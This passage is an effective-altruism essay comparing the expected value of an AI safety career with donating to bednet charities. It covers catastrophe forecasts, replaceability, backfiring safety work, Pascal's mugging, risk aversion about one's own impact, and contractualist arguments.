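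In May 2026 the student added a correction to the post. It had attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but a member pointed out that the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The forecast of when AI would arrive was also three years older than the post had said. The student had used an AI model to find sources, thought other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorsed the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. If one more worker's effect grows in proportion to the risk, as in the student's calculator, the corrected figure raises that effect about 33-fold, to more than 1 in a million. The Samotsvety member had made a separate estimate that was similar.

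One skeptical belief can be enough to reject safety work, although the student also argued that a person would have to hold many at once. The estimate is a product, so one factor close enough to zero makes the whole estimate negligible, whatever the other factors are. For example, a person who thinks today's research has no bearing on the AI systems that will matter already has enough reason to choose bednets.

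### How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

The forecasts that the post collects differ by a factor of more than 60. In a tournament that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, 89 "superforecasters", people with good records of forecasting real-world events, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eighty experts on the risks gave 3%. Even after discussing the question with each other, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, found a median of 5% and an average of about 9%.

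The table shows what these forecasts imply for one full career in a field of 2,000 people. It keeps the student's assumptions that each doubling cuts the risk by 5% of its level and that 30% of a worker's effect is her own. It counts only people alive now.

| Forecasters | Probability of catastrophe | Reduction from one career | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 24 million | 330 |
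| Experts in the same tournament | 3% | 1 in 3.1 million | 2,600 |
| AI researchers (median) | 5% | 1 in 1.8 million | 4,300 |
| Samotsvety | 25% | 1 in 370,000 | 22,000 |

A career of giving saves about 490 lives. With these inputs, safety work is expected to save more for anyone who puts the risk above roughly 0.6%, which includes every group here except the superforecasters. Some of the forecasts concern extinction and others a broader catastrophe. All date from 2022 to 2024, so none accounts for later progress in AI.

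The calculation is least reliable for pessimists. It makes the value of a career proportional to the risk, so someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely should expect to achieve 20 times as much as someone who thinks it is 5% likely. On the logistic curve, the pessimist should expect to achieve about a fifth as much as the other person. The two models give nearly the same results when the risk is low, but differ by a factor of about 100 when it is 99%.

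Whether a pessimist should use the logistic curve or a proportional cut in risk depends on why she is pessimistic. If she thinks humanity has to clear a long series of hurdles and that failing at any of them is fatal, the logistic curve fits her view better, because work on one hurdle usually saves nobody while the others remain. If she expects a single danger that research could remove, a proportional cut is more plausible. Soares's doomed worlds seem to be of the first kind.

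We can't tell from a forecast of catastrophe alone whether the outcome is still open. But informed people disagree widely about the risk despite the available evidence, which is some reason to keep a fair amount of credence in the middle of the range, where one career changes the odds most.

### Whether someone else would have done the work

The student's 30% was a judgment call. The student supported it by noting that applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold each year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold, and took this as a sign that the field can't easily replace people. It could equally mean that people are becoming easier to replace, since an organization that loses one candidate has more others to choose from when more people compete for each place. The student's reading is right only if few of the extra applicants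 are good enough.

Being replaceable lowers a worker's effect but may not remove it, because the person she displaces may do other useful work. If she is somewhat better than the runner-up, she also adds the difference. If she would lower the odds of catastrophe by 7 in a million before accounting for replaceability, it would have to cancel more than 99% of that effect before bednets did more good. For most people who doubt the value of a safety career, replaceability is therefore a weaker reason than others, such as doubt about the effect of the research itself.

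Ability matters as well as replaceability. In the study of Norwegian universities that the student's figures come from, the most productive fifth of researchers produced half of the output, and the less productive half produced 15%. A typical researcher therefore produces less than the average. Someone who can't yet tell how productive she will be can reasonably use the average. After a few years in the field she should have a better idea, and she may find that she could do more good by earning money to fund someone else's research. Several readers of the post thought funding research was a better comparison than bednets in any case.

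A larger doubt about the whole field is that companies have a reason to pay for much of this research themselves, because they want the AI systems they sell to be reliable and to do what customers ask. If a technique would have appeared anyway, a safety researcher who invents it has only brought it forward. This can still lower the risk, unless the technique would have been ready in time regardless. For example, if having the technique in use lowers the risk by 1 in a million for each year before advanced AI arrives, getting it six months early lowers the risk by 1 in 2 million, about eight times the break-even probability.

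Companies have the strongest commercial motive to fix faults that customers notice. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral describes companies that fix the bugs their ordinary tests find but ship products with holes that appear only under attack. Websites, for example, require a capital letter and a number in passwords, which does little for security but impresses customers and investors, who can't tell the difference. By the same reasoning, an AI company would probably have made its products polite and accurate even without a safety movement. It has less reason to look for failures that would appear only in a much more powerful system, so one more person working on such failures seems less likely to duplicate what others would have done.

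Companies' release decisions provide some evidence of how much one worker matters, but it is hard to use. When a company holds back a model because it behaved badly in alignment tests, the tests have changed what the company releases, and the people who designed them probably had some influence. To know how much, an observer would need to know whether the company would have run similar tests without those people, and what it fixed during the delay. If the company releases a successor with the same faults two months later, the tests only delayed the release of a model with those faults by two months.

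When a company drops a promise to pause, this also shows that its policy was not fixed and that competition can undo what safety advocates had won. Anyone who helped secure the promise should therefore count its effect only for the time the company kept it. Both kinds of decision are evidence against the extreme view that nothing anyone does affects how companies behave. But we can't tell from them whether a career lowers the risk by 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, and the comparison with bednets depends on that difference.

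### When safety work makes things worse

The student's model assumes that a safety career can't do harm. Some commenters on the post disagreed. One argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development, and suspected that work on today's models was crowding out research on much more capable ones. Another thought it was very hard to have a neutral effect, because even worthless research takes up attention and exaggerated results encourage false hope.

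Harm counts as a negative effect, as it did for the reckless plan. If a person's work has a probability p of lowering the risk by g, and a probability q of raising it by h, then

expected reduction in risk = (p × g) − (q × h).

In reply, the student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The average is a cut of 8%, so this much doubt about the direction lowers the value of the work by only a fifth. Another commenter cited the research group Rethink Priorities, whose default figures for a small alignment project are a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the project is worth 40% of what it would be if it could only help.

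The table shows different chances of helping for a career that would either lower or raise the risk by 7 in a million.

| Chance that the work helps | Expected reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 in a million | 58,000 |
| 70% | 2.9 in a million | 23,000 |
| 51% | 0.14 in a million | 1,200 |
| 50% | None | 0 |
| 49% | Risk rises by 0.14 in a million | 1,200 lost |

The work does better than donating to bednets if it has more than about a 50.4% chance of helping. But someone whose chance of helping is slightly below 50% loses more lives in expectation than a donor saves in a whole career. The harm may also be larger than the benefit. If it is three times as large, the work must be more than 75% likely to help before it does any good on average.

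Large effects therefore strengthen the case for safety work only if people can tell whether the work helps or harms. The commenter who worried about commercialization advised against starting a safety career without a theory of why earlier work had been harmful and how to avoid repeating that harm. Choosing the right project can matter more than choosing the field. If two projects would each either help or do an equal amount of harm, one with a 90% chance of helping has four times the expected value of one with a 60% chance.

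Three philosophers have argued that safety measures can be harmful because they work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it can't prevent the fall and would only let her climb to a height from which the fall might kill her. The argument about AI runs in parallel:

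1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails, because they postpone the failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

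So people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve fast enough to prevent every failure, so they doubt the obvious reply, which is to deny the first premise. Safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches, and it requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI's ability to protect people roughly keeps pace with its ability to harm them, a brief imbalance could be disastrous, and the later it came, the worse it would be.

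A numerical example shows how strong the argument is. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, AI will soon cause an accident that kills 100,000 people, after which everyone gives up building it. With the measure, there is no early accident, but if the measure ever fails, eight billion people die. The measure is worth having only if the chance that it ever fails is below 1 in 80,000.

This result depends on everyone giving up after the accident. The climber stops climbing once she has broken her leg, but companies and governments might carry on after a disaster, and then the larger disaster would still come. If the early accident has only a 10% chance of making people stop or take enough care to avoid the catastrophe, and the safety measure has a 20% chance of preventing it, the measure is clearly better. In general, if we ignore the comparatively few deaths in the early accident, the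 measure is better whenever it is more likely to prevent the catastrophe than the accident would have been.

Nobody has good evidence about either probability. Cappelen and colleagues also consider that a worse first failure might teach people more, which would favor measures that postpone it. For someone choosing what to work on, the argument is strongest against projects that make AI reliable enough to sell and deploy more widely without making its most dangerous failures less likely. It barely applies to research on whether a system is safe enough to build at all, as long as someone is willing to act on the findings.

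## Whether to prefer a likely small good to a tiny chance of a vast one

If a safety career lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive, while a career of giving to bednet charities saves about 490. Someone who accepts these numbers could still prefer bednets, because the donor is almost sure to save somebody, while the safety career has a 99.9999% chance of not preventing a catastrophe.

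### Which probability has to be tiny

Some people call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging, because it seems to demand a large sacrifice for a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. A common answer is that an AI catastrophe isn't improbable at all. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why this answer fails. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

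Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that he is telling the truth, and that 10<sup>21</sup> people are waiting for the result. Since the coin had a 50% chance of landing heads anyway, handing over the wallet saves five people from hell in expectation. You object that this is a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%, but the chance that your wallet changes the outcome is only 1 in 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

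His reply is no reason to hand over the wallet. The offer is a mugging because the probability that *you* avert the disaster is tiny, and it stays tiny however likely the disaster is. Similarly, a 90% risk of an AI catastrophe is no reason to work on safety if no research could lower it.

Thornley still thinks AI safety work is not a mugging, because one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough. He says the outcome is very much undecided, and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That is a good reason to put the probability far above 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But it doesn't help anyone decide between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 billion, since many people that close to a president have no influence on what the president does.

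Several commenters on the post objected. One said that people who point to the high risk are usually discussing what governments should do, not individuals. Thornley accepted that pointing to the high risk is a good answer in the case of governments, because a government that faces a high risk can probably lower it. Another commenter said he was attacking a straw man, since everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety already doubted that the money would improve the outcome. Thornley replied that whether the money would improve the outcome was the right thing to argue about.

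A third commenter asked for his estimate of the probability, and asked how high it must be to justify a whole career rather than an easy precaution such as wearing a seatbelt. This seems the most useful objection, because the post gives no figure, and a probability that justifies wearing a seatbelt may not justify giving up 490 lives.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, taking one long shot after another can leave them, with high probability, poor and close to death. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended the same approach in a 1714 letter, which Beckstead and Thomas quote in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

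The simplest version of the rule ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But anyone can divide an outcome into less probable ones. A donation of nets might save any of thousands of different groups of children, and each group is very unlikely to be the one saved. Someone who treated each group as a separate outcome would have to ignore the nets' benefits too. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which they call tail discounting, that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties.

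Tail discounting does not favor bednets over AI safety work. Suppose one more safety worker lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%, and the rule excludes the worst and best 0.1% of outcomes. Nearly all of the 10% risk still counts, so the reduction is worth about 8,000 lives in expectation, given a population of 8 billion.

A person who ignores tiny probabilities has a reason to choose bednets only if she cares about her own effect, and so applies the threshold to the difference she makes rather than to the outcomes themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) makes this point, and Thornley draws the same distinction.

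### Wanting to be sure of having helped

Many people care how likely their actions are to make a difference. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give away and believes preventing human extinction is extraordinarily valuable. She thinks a gift for that purpose has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. A gift to a global health charity would do much less good if it worked, but is much more likely to work. Evie may choose global health even if the other gift has a higher expected value.

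Her attitude is *difference-making risk aversion*, a preference for being sure of making some difference oneself, even when a riskier act has a higher expected value. Another of their examples is Mustafa, who is choosing between a bednet charity and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. Giving everything to the slightly better charity would maximize expected value, but splitting the money might lower the chance of doing no good from 50% to 25%.

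This attitude can change the comparison of careers enormously. Suppose a person values each result at the square root of the number of lives she saves, so that saving four people is only twice as good as saving one. A safety career that prevents a catastrophe with probability p is then worth p × √8,000,000,000, and the career of giving is worth √490. The two are equal when

p = √(490 / 8,000,000,000) ≈ 1 in 4,000.

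The break-even probability was 1 in 16 million for someone who simply counts expected lives. Someone whose break-even probability is 1 in 4,000 should give to bednet charities, because even optimistic estimates of what one more safety worker achieves fall far short of that.

Someone who only wants to be confident of having saved at least one person needs much less. At $4,100 per life, Evie's $1,000 would save about a quarter of a life in expectation, so there is a 78% chance that it prevents no deaths. But if nets save lives independently, a total of about $19,000 gives a 99% chance of saving at least one person. A safety researcher who gives $10,000 a year would reach that total in two years, so she can be fairly sure that her life has done some good without giving up her research.

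### The claims of particular people

A person might also choose bednets because of what she owes to others. Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to the people it affects. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Rethink Priorities argues that this theory generally favors the Against Malaria Foundation over work to prevent extinction.

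The first relies on an example of Scanlon's. Jones, a television technician, is trapped against live wires and getting very painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt millions of viewers' broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. Each viewer has a slight complaint against losing the broadcast, while Jones has a serious one against being left there. The viewers cannot combine their complaints, because an act has to be justifiable to each person separately. So we should help Jones, however many people are watching.

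The second step extends this to risks. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Someone can remove Amy's risk or all of the others' risks, but not both. Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably takes priority, because it is much stronger than any other person's.

In the third step, a donor to bednet charities is like someone who helps Amy. Bednets greatly lower the risk for some children, while work against extinction lowers everyone's risk by a tiny amount. By GiveWell's figures for Nigeria, a net that a young child would not otherwise have had lowers the child's risk of death by about 0.45 percentage points, or 1 in 220. That is about 4,500 times the reduction each person gets from a safety career that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million.

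On this view, a safety worker cannot make up for a tiny probability by pointing to the vast number of people who might live later. Any particular future person is extremely unlikely ever to exist, so nobody can do much now for that person's prospects.

Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI would be the better choice if the risk to people now alive, and the amount one person could reduce it, were large enough. It doubts that most people believe they are. For a safety career to do as much for each person as a bed net does for a child, it would have to lower the risk by nearly half a percentage point, far more than anyone should expect of one career.

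This is probably the strongest argument for bednets, since it appeals to what a donor owes other people and not to her wish to feel useful. One weakness is that a donor rarely knows which children will get her nets. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, any of 40 million young children might. A career of giving would save about 340 young children in Nigeria, so it lowers each child's risk by about 1 in 120,000, which is only eight or nine times as much as the safety career does for each person. Rethink Priorities allows many people's claims to outweigh one person's when the claims are close enough in strength, and it is unclear whether these are.

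The other weakness is the verdict about Amy. Helping her prevents half a death in expectation, while helping the 200 prevents two. A hospital that faced this choice 1,000 times and always helped the person in Amy's position would save about 500 people instead of 2,000. If nobody knew in advance who would be in Amy's position, all 201 people would be safer under a policy of helping the larger group, so it is hard to see why they should object to it.

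### How caution about one's own effect can make the world worse

Greaves and colleagues say that some forms of the desire to make a difference oneself conflict with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They do not say that the desire is always wrong. For example, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon hopes for the severe landslide because he would save more people, he cares about something other than the victims.

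Jon can't choose the landslide, so his preference does no harm. But difference-making risk aversion can affect what people choose, as Greaves and colleagues show with a case they call Swap and Sweeten. Someone is about to toss a fair coin. The numbers below can stand for how many people survive.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

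Suppose x is 1. Under A, either 10 or 20 people survive, with equal probability. Under B, either 10 or 21 survive, also with equal probability. Anyone who cares only about the survivors should choose B, since it has the same chance of leaving 10 survivors and otherwise leaves 21 instead of 20.

A person may instead look at her own contribution, comparing each option with doing nothing. A saves 10 people however the coin lands, while B saves nobody if it lands heads and 21 if it lands tails. If she is averse to risk in the difference she makes, she may choose A.

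Under the square-root rule, A is worth √10 and B is worth ½√(20 + x). These are equal when 20 + x = 40, so she prefers A whenever x is below 20. (The 2022 working paper mistakenly gives this figure as 2.5.) If x is 19, she still chooses A, which leaves an average of 15 people alive, over B, which leaves either 10 or 39, an average of 24.5. She is therefore willing to give up many more lives on average than the paper's figure suggests.

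B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Neither bednets nor safety work dominates the other, because safety work gives a slightly higher chance that eight billion people survive, and bednets give a higher chance that eight billion *and 490* do. Swap and Sweeten is a reason to distrust difference-making risk aversion as a general attitude, but it doesn't prove that bednets are the worse prospect.

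Safety work does resemble B in one respect, because it helps in the cases that would otherwise turn out worst. This may give someone who is cautious about how the *world* turns out an extra reason to favor safety work, although Greaves and colleagues note that such caution can sometimes count against it.

In another of their cases, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two people but does harm as bad as, say, losing half a life. The risky project saves either four people or nobody, with equal probability. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed.

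By the square-root rule, the safe project is worth √1.5, or about 1.22, and the risky one is worth ½√4 = 1, so both choose the safe project and together do good worth three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four people for certain, so the risk each avoided was only to his own record.

This applies only partly to AI safety. Rio's failure guarantees Renzo's success, but safety workers in the same world mostly succeed or fail together. Even 10,000 careers that together lower the risk by one percentage point have a 99% chance of preventing no catastrophe. A group that wanted to be sure of its joint effect could still choose bednets, but it would be turning down a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which hardly anyone would call tiny.

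Some people also prefer acts whose probabilities rest on good evidence. GiveWell can point to randomized trials, while estimates of what a safety worker achieves are largely guesses. Greaves and colleagues test this preference with two urns of red and black balls. One urn is known to be half red, and nobody knows the mix in the other. One ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on, and Bussaba wins if the ball from hers is black, while Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet saves 10 people with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If each wants to know her own odds, both choose the known urn, and together they save 10 people. They would have saved more if both had chosen the unknown urn, because one of them would still have been certain to win.

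Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with these preferences want their own lives to be meaningful. They find this hard to defend in someone who hoped to find meaning through benevolence, since she would be giving up some benevolence for meaning. A defender could answer that the preference isn't always about oneself, since many people would also object if a stranger spent a fortune on a project that was 99% likely to achieve nothing. But that objection is weaker if the project had the best prospects for everyone affected.

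### Where "tiny" begins

People often take precautions against very unlikely events. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and airliners can fly and land after losing one. Pilots practice for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each takeoff. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and a pilot who skipped the planning would raise the risk by even less. Yet passengers would be appalled to learn that a pilot had skipped it.

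Such precautions take minutes rather than a whole career, so astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids are a closer comparison. The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits Earth is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and most people are glad someone is watching. But removing a 1 in a million risk to everyone now alive does only about as much expected good as 16 careers of giving to bednet charities. Work against a tiny risk can therefore be sensible without being the best use of one more person's career.

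The size of a probability also depends on whether we consider acts one at a time or together. In Britain, crossing a road once without looking carries very roughly an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who ignored all risks below 1 in 100,000 would never look. If she crossed one road a day for 80 years, she would have about a 20% chance of a serious injury. Similarly, a safety career that lowers the risk from AI by 1 in a million lowers it by about 1 in 80 billion per hour of work. A threshold that sounds reasonable for a whole career would rule out every hour of work in it.

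The evidence behind a probability may matter as much as its size. If astronomers could show from long observation that a new telescope had a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, we could multiply that figure by the lives at stake with some confidence. The stranger's 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> is invented and could be wrong by a factor of billions. The evidence for estimates of a safety worker's impact is somewhere in between. Someone with a poorly supported estimate can reasonably lower it, perhaps by a large factor, but should then use the lowered figure instead of treating it as zero.

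### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that any general policy on tiny probabilities has unwelcome results. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 99.9%, then offers 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and only slightly less likely, so each looks like a clear improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, and she dies that night.

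There are three ways to respond. A *reckless* theory implies that every trade is worth making, and so that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A *timid* theory implies that at least one trade is not worth making, because no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for the slightly lower probability. The third response is to deny that if the second ticket is better than the first and the third is better than the second, the third must be better than the first.

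Timidity is difficult to maintain, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to redesign it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That is surely an improvement. A second redesign raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may reject this final machine in favor of the original, even though every redesign seemed clearly worthwhile.

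Timid theories can also make a choice depend on things that have nothing to do with it. Some timid theories hold that there is an upper limit to how good the world can be. If wonderful civilizations once existed in distant galaxies, the world may already be close to that limit, in which case lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. It is hard to believe that the importance of helping them depends on what happened long ago in another galaxy.

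A person who ignores probabilities below a fixed threshold, such as 1 in 100,000, must also prefer a chance just above the threshold of saving one person to a chance just below it of saving any number of people. She may still accept a terrible gamble with a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of success, which is barely more likely than the chances she ignores. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule either still favors some gambles of this kind or leads to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't avoid the problem.

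Recklessness has its own problems. The St. Petersburg game offers a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person who has just played would therefore swap her prize, whatever it was, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general face a version of this problem, even those that don't rely on expected value.

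Reckless people may also become obsessed with infinite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that nobody can ever produce infinite value. They could use their resources to build a utopia, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to produce infinite value. They will keep looking even as repeated failures make them more certain that the search is hopeless.

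This paradox relies on prizes that grow without limit, so someone choosing between safety work and bednets can avoid much of it. The number of people alive today is fixed, and even the number who could ever live may be finite. She can make this choice by multiplying probabilities by lives without committing to accept every trade the devil might offer.

### Placing the probabilities on the scale

The table shows, for each probability, how many fair coin tosses in a row would have to land heads to match it and how many of the devil's trades it would take to reach it. The last column counts only the eight billion people now alive.

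| Chance that one career prevents a catastrophe | Coin tosses | Devil's trades | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20 | 13,800 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 16 million (break-even) | 24 | 16,600 | 490 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 33 | 23,000 | 0.8 |
| 2<sup>-75</sup> | 75 | 52,000 | 0.0000000000002 |

People act on chances of around 1 in a million in aviation and when they vote. At those odds, safety work does more expected good than bednets even if only people now alive count. Someone who counts only those people never has to worry about a Pascal's mugging here, because once the probability falls below about 1 in 16 million, bednets do more expected good.

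The worry begins when the argument relies on the number of future people to make up for a smaller probability. Greenblatt's deliberately low figure for the chance that Soares's whole existence changes the outcome is 1 in 10 billion. At that probability, safety work would match the career of giving only if about five trillion lives were at stake. That isn't an absurd number of future people. But few people give up 40 years of other work for a chance this small, and nobody has good enough evidence to distinguish it from a chance 1,000 times smaller. Declining safety work at these odds is consistent with how people usually treat risk.

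A career with only a 2<sup>-75</sup> chance of mattering would be a Pascal's mugging if anything is, but hardly anyone could reasonably think her chance is that low. Suppose she gives only a 1 in a trillion chance to living in an open world where her career would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million. Her overall chance of preventing a catastrophe is then 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, about 38,000 times 2<sup>-75</sup>.

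Soares applied 2<sup>-75</sup> only to worlds that were already doomed. If he gives open worlds a 10% chance, and his work is as likely to prevent a catastrophe there as hers, his overall chance of preventing one is 1 in 10 million. Gelman and his colleagues thought a similar chance of deciding an election could make voting worthwhile.
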